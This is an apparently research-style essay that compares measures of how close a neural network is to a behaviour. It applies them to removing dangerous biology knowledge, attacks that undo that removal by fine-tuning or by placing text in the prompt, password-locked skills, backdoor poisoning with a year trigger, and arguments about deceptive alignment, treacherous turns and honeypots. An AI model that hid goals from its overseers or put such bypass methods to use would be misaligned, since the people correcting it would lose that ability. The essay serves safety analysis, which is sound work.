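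Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering is an artefact of how the weights are scaled, but their results on new questions support a weaker conclusion. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3% and the rescaled filtered model 54.0%, so rescaling closed about 60% of the gap. The remaining 6 points could be noise, since each model had only three runs and their scores varied by several points. O'Brien and colleagues' longest run was also about 34 times as long as these runs. Filtering may well have a real effect that is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

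### The cheapest route

An attacker who holds the weights can choose any method, so the relevant quantity is again E(B | θ), the least effort that any available method requires. A successful attack gives an upper limit on E, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit.

The network with two weights shows why. Gradient descent never leaves a = b = 0, so the gradient distance is infinite. But if one first changes both weights to 0.1, eight gradient steps of size 0.5 bring the output within 1% of the target. Anyone who understands the network can set both weights directly to 1.

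Defences for language models have failed in similar ways. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, but Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings against it and reached the same accuracy as with the original model. TAR resisted eight of the nine fine-tuning attacks that Che and colleagues tried, but it reduced the model's conversation score from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2. Deeb and Roger also say that TAR fails against attacks that train only a small add-on to the model. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

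Some ways of restoring removed knowledge require no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models could then answer well, because they could still read about the facts that filtering had removed. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt.

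At three bits per token, a 350-token abstract takes about 1,000 bits, so by description length the missing fact is close to the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. This is less reassuring if the task involves combining many documents to solve a new problem.

Developers rarely publish tests of these routes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model with known reports of adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

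### Scoring the risk of a release

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest scoring the risk of publishing a model by I(T at level d; θ), the number of bits by which the weights shorten the description of a dangerous task T. If the number is low, the weights do not make the task easier. The score usefully subtracts what people could do without the model.

Description length also separates unlearning from filtering. Training on 128 examples of 500 tokens restored much of the removed knowledge in Che and colleagues' unlearned models. At three bits per token, those examples take up about 24 kilobytes. The papers O'Brien and colleagues used for training contained about 152 million distinct tokens, or 57 megabytes at the same rate, and even training on all of them may not fully restore a filtered model. Both figures are upper bounds.

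The score is hard to measure because nobody knows how long the shortest program would be without the model. If evaluators miss a short program that uses the weights, they will underestimate how much the weights help, and the release will look safer than it is.

Even an exact score could be misleading, because it doesn't account for computation. Suppose a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights encrypted with a 256-bit key and keeps the key secret. Anyone with the key needs only a slightly longer program than with the plain weights, so the score is almost as high. But the file is useless without the key, so publishing it is almost harmless.

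The score can also be far too low if we assume that attackers already have the public pretraining text, an assumption Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not make. The published weights then shorten the description by at most the length of a retraining script, as with Pythia 31M, even though they save an attacker all the compute needed for pretraining.

A score based on cost avoids both problems. If E(B) is the cheapest way to get the behaviour without the published weights, their value to an attacker is

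E(B) − E(B | θ)

Both terms must include computation, data and skill, which can differ greatly in size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for $47–79 of computing time. They estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and treat this as enough to reverse the filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reports only that its models resisted up to that point, so a full reversal may cost more.

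At that price per token, the 2.09 million tokens that Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed would cost about 34 cents, and less on a model as small as theirs. A twentyfold increase in gradient distance therefore adds almost nothing to an attacker's costs at this scale. It could matter more if the advantage keeps growing with model size.

Data can cost far more than computation. The WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert time to get good training data. For the protein models, the removed sequences came from an existing database, so this obstacle was much smaller. The same filtering method can therefore protect much better when the removed material is hard to get elsewhere.

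Fine-tuning takes skill mainly at the start. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has what they need to run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not be able to fine-tune a language model. For them, the easiest way to get the behaviour may be to use a prompt, or a model that someone else has fine-tuned and published.

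## Whether a random network already contains a deceptive agent

Removed knowledge can come back because training once put it into the weights. Some AI safety researchers have claimed that an unwanted behaviour can exist even in an untrained network. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski (2021) argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that randomly initialised networks already contain deceptive agents.

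The worry behind this question is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and behaves as its developers want so that training won't change the goal. It acts on the goal once nobody can correct it. Demski's argument depends only on the observable part of this, the treacherous turn, in which a system looks aligned until an opportune moment and then behaves differently. The treacherous turn is an input-output function, so the four measures apply to it.

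### Demski's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Call the real training regime T.
2. Someone clever enough could construct another regime, T′, which produces a network that does the same or nearly the same on T's data but behaves harmfully on some other inputs.
3. By lottery-ticket reasoning, whatever allows T′ to work (the "ticket") is already in the network when we train it on T.
4. The ticket performs well on T, so nothing in T counts against it. There may be a good chance that training on T finds it and produces a network that behaves as if we had trained it on T′.

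For example, suppose T trains a model to write code on a million examples. T′ uses the same million and adds a thousand in which the prompt gives the year as 2035 and the answer contains a security hole. Starting from the same random weights, either regime could produce a model that writes good code for the original million prompts. Security researchers call this kind of data poisoning a backdoor attack.

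Demski devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but then became less sure that the conclusion was silly.

If the conclusion holds, it undercuts safety plans that work like a proof by induction. Such a plan starts from weights at which the network is harmless (the base case) and uses a training method that never turns a harmless network into a deceptive one (the inductive step). Its supporters hope training will stay within a "basin of corrigibility", a region of models that accept correction. According to Demski, most proposals concentrate on the inductive step and may simply rely on random weights not being deceptive. If the random network already contains a deceptive agent, the base case fails and the training method's guarantee doesn't apply.

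Demski also gives a version of the argument without subnetworks. If a large network is a big collection of hypotheses, and learning sorts through them to find a good one, then a network that could learn either honest or deceptive behaviour must contain both at the start. Demski admits that this version is a bit sloppy.

### The tangent-space version

It isn't clear from the argument what a ticket is. A masked subnetwork is a poor candidate, because deleting connections changes what the remaining units compute. John Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the tickets are functions instead. If f(x, θ) is the network's output on input x, then after a small change Δθ to the starting weights θ₀ the output is approximately

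F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

The last term multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and adds up the results. The tangent space is the set of all functions F that some Δθ gives, however large the change. Training then amounts to solving one linear equation for each training example (x_n, y_n), with one unknown per weight:

y_n = f(x_n, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x_n, θ₀)

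A network with more weights than training examples usually has many solutions. In Wentworth's picture, training throws out the tickets that don't fit the data and effectively picks one of the others at random.

Rosati and colleagues' two-weight network shows what this definition covers. It outputs a·b·x, so its slope is b·x with respect to a and a·x with respect to b. At a = 0 and b = 1, the tangent space contains every multiple of x, including the function that returns its input unchanged. At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero, so the tangent space contains only the function that always outputs 0.

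This definition makes it almost trivially true that the ticket for T′ is already present. A network with a billion weights can satisfy the million equations from T plus a thousand that require a security hole, if the slopes on different inputs are independent enough. It could satisfy any other thousand equations just as easily. The tangent space therefore contains deceptive functions much as a long random string contains a file.

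But once the starting weights are fixed, gradient descent does not pick a solution at random. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that gradient descent on a linear least-squares problem, starting from zero, ends at the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, and that this result carries over almost unchanged to networks for which the linear approximation holds. In those networks, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the starting weights that fits the data.

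Suppose a network has two weights and at first outputs 0 for every input. The output's slopes with respect to the weights are (1, 1) on the only training input and (0, 1) on a trigger input that training never includes. The training target is 2, and changing the weights by either (1, 1) or (3, −1) fits it exactly. On the trigger, the first change gives 1 and the second gives −1, which we can take to be the harmful answer. Every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so training produces the first change and never the second.

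The same holds for larger networks in this regime. Adding equations for the trigger cannot make the smallest solution smaller, so training on T ends at the T′ ticket only if the smallest change that fits T already gives the harmful answers. Gradient descent is therefore biased against the ticket, even though the ticket fits every example in T. The remaining randomness comes from the starting weights, which determine the slopes and the initial outputs.

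Large networks often leave this regime. Lavie and colleagues describe it as a limit that networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide, under the standard scaling of the weights. In that limit, the weights barely move during training and the internal representations stay fixed. Outside this regime, the representations adapt to the task, which can happen even in an infinitely wide network, depending on how the size of the starting weights and the learning rate scale with width.

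Some architectures may be unable to reach the limit in practice. In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. They calculate that the network would need more than 10^24 units per layer to reach the limit on MNIST digits and more than 10^29 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their version compares whole training images with one another and has no trainable parts, so these numbers don't apply directly to language models, though they argue that trainable attention has the same problem.

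The linear limit also leaves out much of what makes large models useful. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (2021), an online essay, points out that units inside such a network cannot learn to represent curves, elements of grammar or cats, and that these models can't do transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which features do change during training in this regime, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as a feature. A deceptive agent would presumably need internal representations of its training and of its own plans. If training has to build these representations, the random network did not already contain the agent.

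### Objections and replies

Even if a deceptive ticket is present from the start, harmless tickets that fit T equally well may outnumber it, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski accepts this as a possible defence of the base case, if harmless tickets outnumber deceptive ones by enough for the particular safety plan.

T′ might also create the deception instead of finding it. Perhaps someone could brainwash you to become violent when you hear a code word and behave normally otherwise. The "ticket" that makes this possible is inside you now, but it is just you, and the code word has no effect because nobody has brainwashed you. Demski agrees that this analogy fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, where a ticket is only a subnetwork that trains well, and that this would remove the worry. The analogy fits the tangent-space version less well, because there each ticket is already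 a complete function and training only selects one.

A slight tendency to deceive also might not grow. Gradient descent strengthens a tendency only if doing so lowers the loss, and deceiving badly doesn't lower it. Similarly, when a network learns the parity of many bits, a partial solution barely lowers the loss until it is nearly complete. Demski agrees but replies that training methods differ in how much deception it takes to subvert them, so anyone who relies on a basin has to address the question.

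The most general objection to saying that a random network contains a deceptive agent is that a rock contains one in the same sense. If we treat a rock as a giant mixture of computations, we can surely find some that implement a deceptive agent. Gradient descent can strengthen part of a network, and nothing similar happens to a rock. But relying on that difference changes the claim to one about what gradient descent would strengthen, which we can't determine from the starting weights alone.

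### Where the meaning of "contains" changes

The argument wrongly infers that ordinary training may well find the ticket from the claim that the ticket is already present. Whether the ticket is present depends on what T′ can produce, but whether ordinary training may well find it depends on what T is likely to produce.

The change is easy to see with gradient distance because its definition includes the training data. A successful backdoor attack shows that G(B | θ₀; A, T′) is finite, where B is the treacherous turn, A is the training method and T′ is the poisoned training data. The conclusion also requires G(B | θ₀; A, T) to be finite, where T has no poisoned examples. In the example with slopes (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first distance is finite and the second is infinite.

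For search cost, the difference between T and T′ is the checker. The checker for T′ tests for the security hole, so it can identify the deceptive network. The checker for T passes both deceptive and harmless networks, so a searcher using it stops at whichever kind turns up first.

Measured by description length, the random network contains almost nothing of the deceptive agent, because a short seed generates the random weights. The deceptive network is described by the script for T′ together with its data. The thousand poisoned examples, or a rule that generates them, make the network deceptive, and neither the random weights nor T supplies them.

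Under prior probability, both claims can be true without making deception likely. A random network has some tiny chance of computing a deceptive function that fits T, and guess and check would not reject that function. But it would not reject the harmless functions that fit T either, so

P(deceptive | T) / P(harmless | T) = P(deceptive) / P(harmless)

where both probabilities on the right count only functions that fit the data. If they are 2^−1,020 and 2^−1,000, the odds are about one in a million both before and after training. The fact that T doesn't count against the deceptive function tells us only that the odds stay the same.

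*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that is close to a T′. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of new ones, where guessing gives 50%. With ordinary training, networks also fitted the training examples but got 98.5% of the new ones right.

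Belrose and Pope say that the bad networks are usually quite close to the good ones in weight space. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot made by t-SNE, a method that can badly distort distances, so the plot is weak evidence. The experiment does show that ordinary training can avoid a network that fits the training data almost perfectly. But the bad networks in the experiment only make mistakes, and deceptive ones could be more or less common.

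### Simplicity and path dependence

Evan Hubinger, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training favours deceptive models. He assumes training so thorough that a model must fully understand the intended objective to perform well. Three kinds of model could then perform perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the intended objective as its own goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
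- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and does what the developers want so that it will get through training unchanged.

Deceptive and aligned models look the same in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger considers both high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, runs on the same data can produce very different models because of what happens along the way. Copies of the language model BERT, for example, sometimes generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. If path dependence is low, nearly all runs end at the same simple solution. Part of Hubinger's evidence for this is that Mingard and colleagues found agreement between training and random sampling. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception in both cases.

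For high path dependence, he compares the length and steepness of the path to each kind of model. Early in training, a model learns proxies, which are rough substitutes for the objective. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level learned to go right.

Gradient descent can reach internal alignment only by perfecting the model's proxies before the model understands its training process, and each correction brings a smaller gain than the last. Corrigible alignment requires the model to identify exactly whose wishes count and how to interpret them, and each error lowers performance.

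Deception requires only one simple change, turning the existing proxies into long-term goals. A model that can plan and understands its training will then work out that it should behave well for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. The goal's content no longer affects the loss, so gradient descent puts almost no pressure on it to change.

This argument is about gradient distance, measured from a capable model rather than from random weights. It also resolves the doubt about weak deception, because by the time the goal changes, the model already has the skills that make deception useful. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a model learns to plan and to understand its training before its goals settle. Hubinger thinks pretraining alone will probably not produce deception, because predicting text is a relatively simple objective. In the discussion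 of Belrose and Pope's essay, he is most worried about the training that comes after pretraining.

For low path dependence, Hubinger compares how much code is needed to specify an internally aligned model, a corrigibly aligned model and a deceptive model. All three need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so the code differs only in the goal. The internally aligned model needs code for the whole objective, and the corrigibly aligned model needs code that points to it. The deceptive model needs code only for the simplest long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, however complicated the objective is. It also has to work out at every step what the developers want, but according to Hubinger this takes more computation and no more code.

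A bias towards fast computation would therefore favour the honest models. Hubinger doubts that developers can use one in practice, because he suspects that selecting for the least computation makes models generalise badly. He bases this on a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger expresses in bits how hard developers would have to push training away from deception. If they needed ten bits, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1, a fairly simple measure such as combining several models might be enough. They might have to redesign training completely if they needed 10,000. He says it is unclear how many bits they would need.

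The simplicity argument uses the code length C(B), which doesn't involve the starting weights, so it doesn't depend on whether the random network already contains a deceptive agent. We can use it to predict the result of training only if gradient descent is more likely to find functions with shorter code. This isn't always true, since the full parity function has very short code and gradient descent from ordinary starting weights doesn't find it.

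### Counting arguments and the replies

Hubinger also presents the simplicity argument as a counting argument. There is essentially one way for a model to be internally aligned and several ways for it to be corrigibly aligned, but almost any long-term goal can make it deceptive. Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar argument in his report *Scheming AIs*, though he finds a vaguer version more convincing.

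Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples. Nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong, yet networks do generalise to new sums. We could predict the outcome from the count only if training were equally likely to produce each function, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to assume this. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

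Hubinger replied that they had counted functions when they should have counted the ways to implement them. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long, a general rule takes 100 bits, and a table of the training examples takes 600. The rule leaves 900 bits free for comments or other padding, so 2^900 programs implement it. The table leaves 400 bits, which can specify any answers to new questions, so there are only 2^400 memorising programs. By this count, programs that generalise are 2^500 times as common as programs that memorise.

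The same method can favour deception. If the intended goal takes 300 bits to specify, while a deceptive model needs 50 bits of extra code and can have any goal that the other 250 bits happen to encode, deceptive programs are 2^250 times as common as aligned ones. Different numbers could make aligned programs more common, and nobody knows the right numbers for a neural network.

The example also assumes that a network stores its goal separately from the rest of its machinery. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They think goals are ways of describing behaviour, and training a whole network for a task usually works better than building it from reusable parts.

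They also think that what is known about inductive bias is evidence against deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, as Teney and colleagues found for random ReLU networks, whereas a treacherous turn is a large change in response to a subtle cue. Backdoor attacks show that networks can learn such functions when the training data require it, but how often they learn them otherwise is an open question.

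The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Hubinger says he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks. He would be happy to count over the network's actual weights but thinks nobody understands them well enough. His critics answered that the correct method would count each setting of the weights in proportion to its prior probability, which is its probability under the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights.

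*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a later essay, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. This probability is undefined until someone specifies how to draw the chord. It is one third if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

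One reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling goals. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author thinks counting arguments still provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems.

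*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates deceptive alignment as anything from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.

### The probability that training ends there

What both sides want to know is how likely a given training process is to end at a deceptive function:

q(B | A, T) = Pr[ method A on data T ends at a network that shows B ]

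The probability q is taken over both the random starting weights and the random order of the data. We can estimate it directly by training many networks and counting how many show B. If none of 3,000 runs shows B, we can be 95% confident that q is below 0.1%, the figure that Belrose and Pope suggest.

Training a network many times and checking each result is impractical for deception. Mingard and colleagues could train a small network a million times, but such a network can't plan to deceive anyone. Models that could are far too expensive to train even thousands of times. There is also no reliable way to check for deception, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Hubinger suggests honeypots, situations in which a model wrongly believes it could get away with misbehaving. He expects them to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models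 improve.

Researchers can measure q for simpler choices. In an example Hubinger cites, a network learned to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another. When the colours were swapped, it always went by colour. Both rules fitted the training data equally well, but q was close to 1 for the colour rule and close to 0 for the shape rule.

The agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin shows how strongly q can depend on the data. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. In both examples, the developers could see and test the difference, but a deceptive model would conceal it.

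Estimating volumes is less direct but takes less computation. Scherlis and Belrose have used this method to compare a deliberately spoiled image network with an ordinary one. Comparing a deliberately backdoored language model with a clean copy in the same way would estimate the prior odds of at least one kind of treacherous turn. But the simplest version of their estimator typically gives volumes that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Unless the improved version is far more accurate, its error could hide even a difference of 10,000 bits.

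The argument for using prior probability is that we can define it, and at least try to estimate it, without repeating the training. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments with correct labels, the probabilities that training and sampling gave a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. If this held for large models, the optimiser would usually change the odds between two functions by less than 7 bits. It could reverse a prior advantage of 5 bits but not one of 10,000 bits, so a rough estimate of the prior might be enough to settle the dispute.

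The case for q is that the optimiser sometimes matters far more than this. With some random labels, most of Mingard and colleagues' training runs ended at functions that sampling never produced. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than plain gradient descent because they partly cancel the extra volume that the architecture gives to simple functions. Prior probability also leaves out path dependence, the effect of what a model learns first on what it learns next. The training that worries Hubinger most starts from pretrained weights, so a probability based on random starting weights is weak evidence about its outcome.

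An argument about inductive bias must therefore use q, the optimiser's distribution, for the relevant training stage. Prior probability can replace q where the two are known to agree, but most of the evidence that they agree comes from small networks that classify images or film reviews.

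## The cases compared, and whether one combined measure could rank them

In most of the cases so far, whether the network already contained the behaviour depends on which measure is used. The table lists eight behaviours from the seven cases. It gives each behaviour's rarity, log2(1/p), instead of its prior probability p, so that a low entry means "close" in every column.

| Behaviour and starting point | Description length given the weights | Search cost | Rarity, log2(1/p) | Gradient distance |
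|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, masked random network | High: 61 million bits | High for guessing masks, moderate for edge-popup | Not measured | Moderate: 100 passes through the images |
| Secret parity on 100 bits, untrained layered network | Low: 100 bits | High for guessing, low for elimination | High: at least 100 bits for a typical subset | High |
| Full parity, untrained recurrent network | Low: a 12-bit seed | Low for guessing | Low: about 12 bits | High for long sequences |
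| Pythia 31M's predictions, untrained network | High without the training text | High for guessing, moderate for training | High: an estimated 1.2 billion bits | Moderate: one pretraining run |
| Arithmetic word problems, pretrained language model | Low: 400 to 4,400 bits | Low for random weight changes | Low near the pretrained weights: about 7 bits | Low: 200 steps |
| Password-locked skill, locked model | Low: 38 bits | High for guessing, low for fine-tuning | Apparently high near the locked weights | Low: often one demonstration |
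| Unlearned biology knowledge, unlearned model | Low: at most 24 kilobytes | High for prompting, low for fine-tuning | Not measured | Low: at most 16 steps |
| Treacherous turn, untrained network | High: a training script and its data | Undefined until someone names a checker | Not measured | Undefined until someone names the data |

A value of 100 bits is low in the second column, where it means writing down 100 bits. The same value is high in the fourth column, where it means making 2^100 random draws, which is infeasible.

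Description length and gradient distance disagree in both directions. A secret parity has a short description, but the gradients carry almost no information about which subset it uses. The ImageNet mask takes an extremely long description, but the labelled images supply the information needed to find it. Rarity and gradient distance also disagree in both directions. The recurrent parity network works with rough weights, which are common but hard to reach by gradient descent. Pythia needs precise weights, which gradient descent reaches but random draws do not.

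The password lock shows that description length and rarity can disagree, since a short prompt can unlock a skill even when few random changes to the weights would. A 38-bit string unlocks the skill, but random noise in the weights barely did so in Le and colleagues' tests.

Search cost depends heavily on the search method. In five of the eight rows, it is high for one method and much lower for another. Only guess and check has a search cost with a fixed relation to another column, since it always takes about 1/p draws, where p is the prior probability.

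### Adding time to the description

Perhaps the measures disagree only because description length ignores running time, so a few lines of code that try every mask count as a short description.

Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. In the notation of Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, the measure is

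Kt(x | y) = the smallest value of length(p) + log2 t, over programs p that read y and print x within t steps

Here x is what the searcher wants, such as a mask, a prompt or a set of weights, and y is what the searcher already has. The program that tries every mask may have to test about 2^61,000,000 of them. Its running time now adds about 61 million bits, so it saves nothing over listing the mask itself, which takes about as many bits.

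Kt also has a search method to go with it. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the idea with two programs that might solve a problem. If you run both at half speed and stop when either succeeds, you need at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin's universal search does this with all programs at once, and gives shorter programs a larger share of the time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out a version that runs them one after another:

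1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of length up to log2 t for t · 2^(−length) steps, and check whatever it prints.
3. If nothing passes, double t and repeat.

Suppose a program of L bits needs T steps to print a solution and have it checked. The search gives it that many steps in the first round whose budget reaches 2^L · T, and all the rounds through that one take fewer than 4 · 2^L · T steps in total. The search therefore finds a 45-bit program that needs 16 steps slightly before a 20-bit program that needs a billion steps, since their products are about 2^49 and 2^50. Ignoring the time spent on checks, the logarithm of the search time is Kt, up to a constant.

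Levin states that, for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, this search is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor. The factor is 2^L, where L is the competing method's length in bits, and it is constant because it stays the same as the problems grow. Achille and Soatto (2025) call it potentially astronomical in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. For a 1,000-bit method, it is about 10^301.

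### Parity with time included

Listing the subset that defines a secret parity on 10,000 input bits takes 10,000 bits. With enough labelled examples, a searcher can instead recover the subset by Gaussian elimination. If a program for this takes 1,000 bits, its roughly 10^12 (about 2^40) operations add another 40, so Kt is at most about 1,040. The examples therefore bring the parity much closer by this measure, but no closer for gradient descent. Universal search would also need around 2^1,040 steps to find elimination, while someone who knows algebra can run it in about 2^40.

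One line of code, written without any examples, computes the full parity in about one step per input bit, yet gradient descent from ordinary starting weights fails to learn it. Leaving out running time therefore cannot be why description length does not predict this result.

Kt also leaves out how much the checker reveals. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies searchers who see only a score for each candidate program. In one family of problems, the program contains a hidden binary number, and the score improves only when a whole block of its bits is right. For k hidden bits in blocks of size b, the best possible method needs on average

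1 + (k/b) · (2^b − 1)/2 queries

With 40 hidden bits, the search takes 21 queries for blocks of one bit, about 2,050 for blocks of ten and about 550 billion for a single block of 40. The programs have about the same length and running time in all three cases, so neither can account for the difference in search cost. In a related family where the score reveals nothing until all the bits are right, a searcher who reads the target sequence itself can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per bit.

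### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a time limit instead of adding time to the length. They start from a random source of data X, which is usually a whole data set. A candidate program P must be able to draw samples and give the probability of any possible data set within the limit T. The best program minimises a two-part code:

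length(P) + average of log2(1/P(X))

The first part is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first part epiplexity and the second part time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

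Pseudorandom data show how this differs from Kt. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably tell from coin flips. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. Every output has a low Kt, because a short program containing the seed can print that output quickly. But an observer who doesn't know the seed can predict almost none of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, such data have close to maximum entropy and their epiplexity is close to a constant.

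Much of the contrast comes from averaging over seeds. If the seed is fixed, the best program can contain it. The entropy then falls to about zero, and the epiplexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. The definition does not count the work of finding that seed.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity and entropy. The length of a list of a network's weights would greatly exaggerate how much the network had learned, so they encode the training run that produces the weights instead. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new batch lies above the final loss. This sum, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, estimates the epiplexity, and the final loss on test data gives the entropy. The area is small both for trivial data, where the loss drops at once, and for noise,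 where it never drops.

A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the divergence between the two at each step. It takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler method, which typically gives values several times larger, but the two methods mostly agree on which data sets have more structure.

They tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule from their own state and their neighbours'. The rules are all equally short, but running them 48 times gave very different results. Rule 15 gave little structure or randomness, Rule 30 gave almost pure randomness, and Rule 54 gave a good deal of both.

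### Applying epiplexity to parity and the password lock

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 random inputs of 100 bits each, and each label is the parity of the same secret subset of the input bits. A program that contains the subset predicts every label, so about 100 bits and a little code replace 1,000 bits of labels. By the definition, the labels given the inputs have an epiplexity of little more than 100 bits and an entropy of zero.

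The estimate gives the opposite result. An ordinary network trained on fresh examples of this parity makes no progress, so the area under its loss curve is about zero and every label counts as random. The estimate therefore agrees with gradient distance, while the definition agrees with description length. Finzi and colleagues mention restricting the programs to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. That would remove the conflict by making the definition depend on the search method.

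For the password lock, a program that can read the locked weights needs 38 bits for the password, plus a little code to add it to each question and run the model. An estimate based on fine-tuning should also be small, because the loss falls after a few demonstrations. Neither value reflects the years it would take to guess the password.

### Running, finding and checking

Running a behaviour means producing one output with the finished network and instructions. Finding it means obtaining those instructions, and checking it means testing one candidate. For the 100-bit parity, running takes at most 99 additions, and finding the subset by elimination takes about 1.1 million operations. Checking a candidate subset on 20 new examples takes about 2,000 operations, and a wrong subset has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

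For the password lock, guessing the password takes on average over three billion times as many operations as fine-tuning on one demonstration. By the usual approximation, which Finzi and colleagues also use, a network with N weights needs about 2N operations per token to run and 6N to train. A network with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 7 × 10^12 operations to process a question and answer totalling 500 tokens. Checking each password guess takes at least one such run, so the 104 billion guesses needed on average take at least about 7 × 10^23 operations. Ten passes of fine-tuning on one 500-token demonstration take about 2 × 10^14.

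Kt ranks the two routes in the opposite order. Suppose the searcher already has the locked model, a fine-tuning script and the demonstration. A program that prints the right password is about 38 bits long and takes hardly any time to run. Running the script takes almost no further instructions, but its operations add about 48 bits. The password has the lower Kt because Kt leaves out the checks, which are nearly all the computation in guessing.

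| Measure | Running | Finding | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | No | No | No |
| Kt | Only the time to print the instructions | Yes, by universal search | No |
| Duration of universal search | Only the time to print the instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Epiplexity and entropy, as defined | Yes, as a limit | No | No |
| Epiplexity and entropy, as estimated | Yes, as a limit | One training run | No |

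The estimate's time limit covers one training run and the evaluation, but not the other runs that Finzi and colleagues used to choose their settings. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to market data, replaces the single limit with a list with separate entries for training, evaluation, memory and the search for good settings.

Search can also become part of the computation a network performs on each input. Finzi and colleagues applied Rule 30 to 32-bit inputs, hid h of those bits from a language model and trained it to predict the result. Generating the data was easy, but the computation the model needed to reach its final loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model had to consider all 2^h possible values of the hidden bits for every input.

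### Arguments for a single scale

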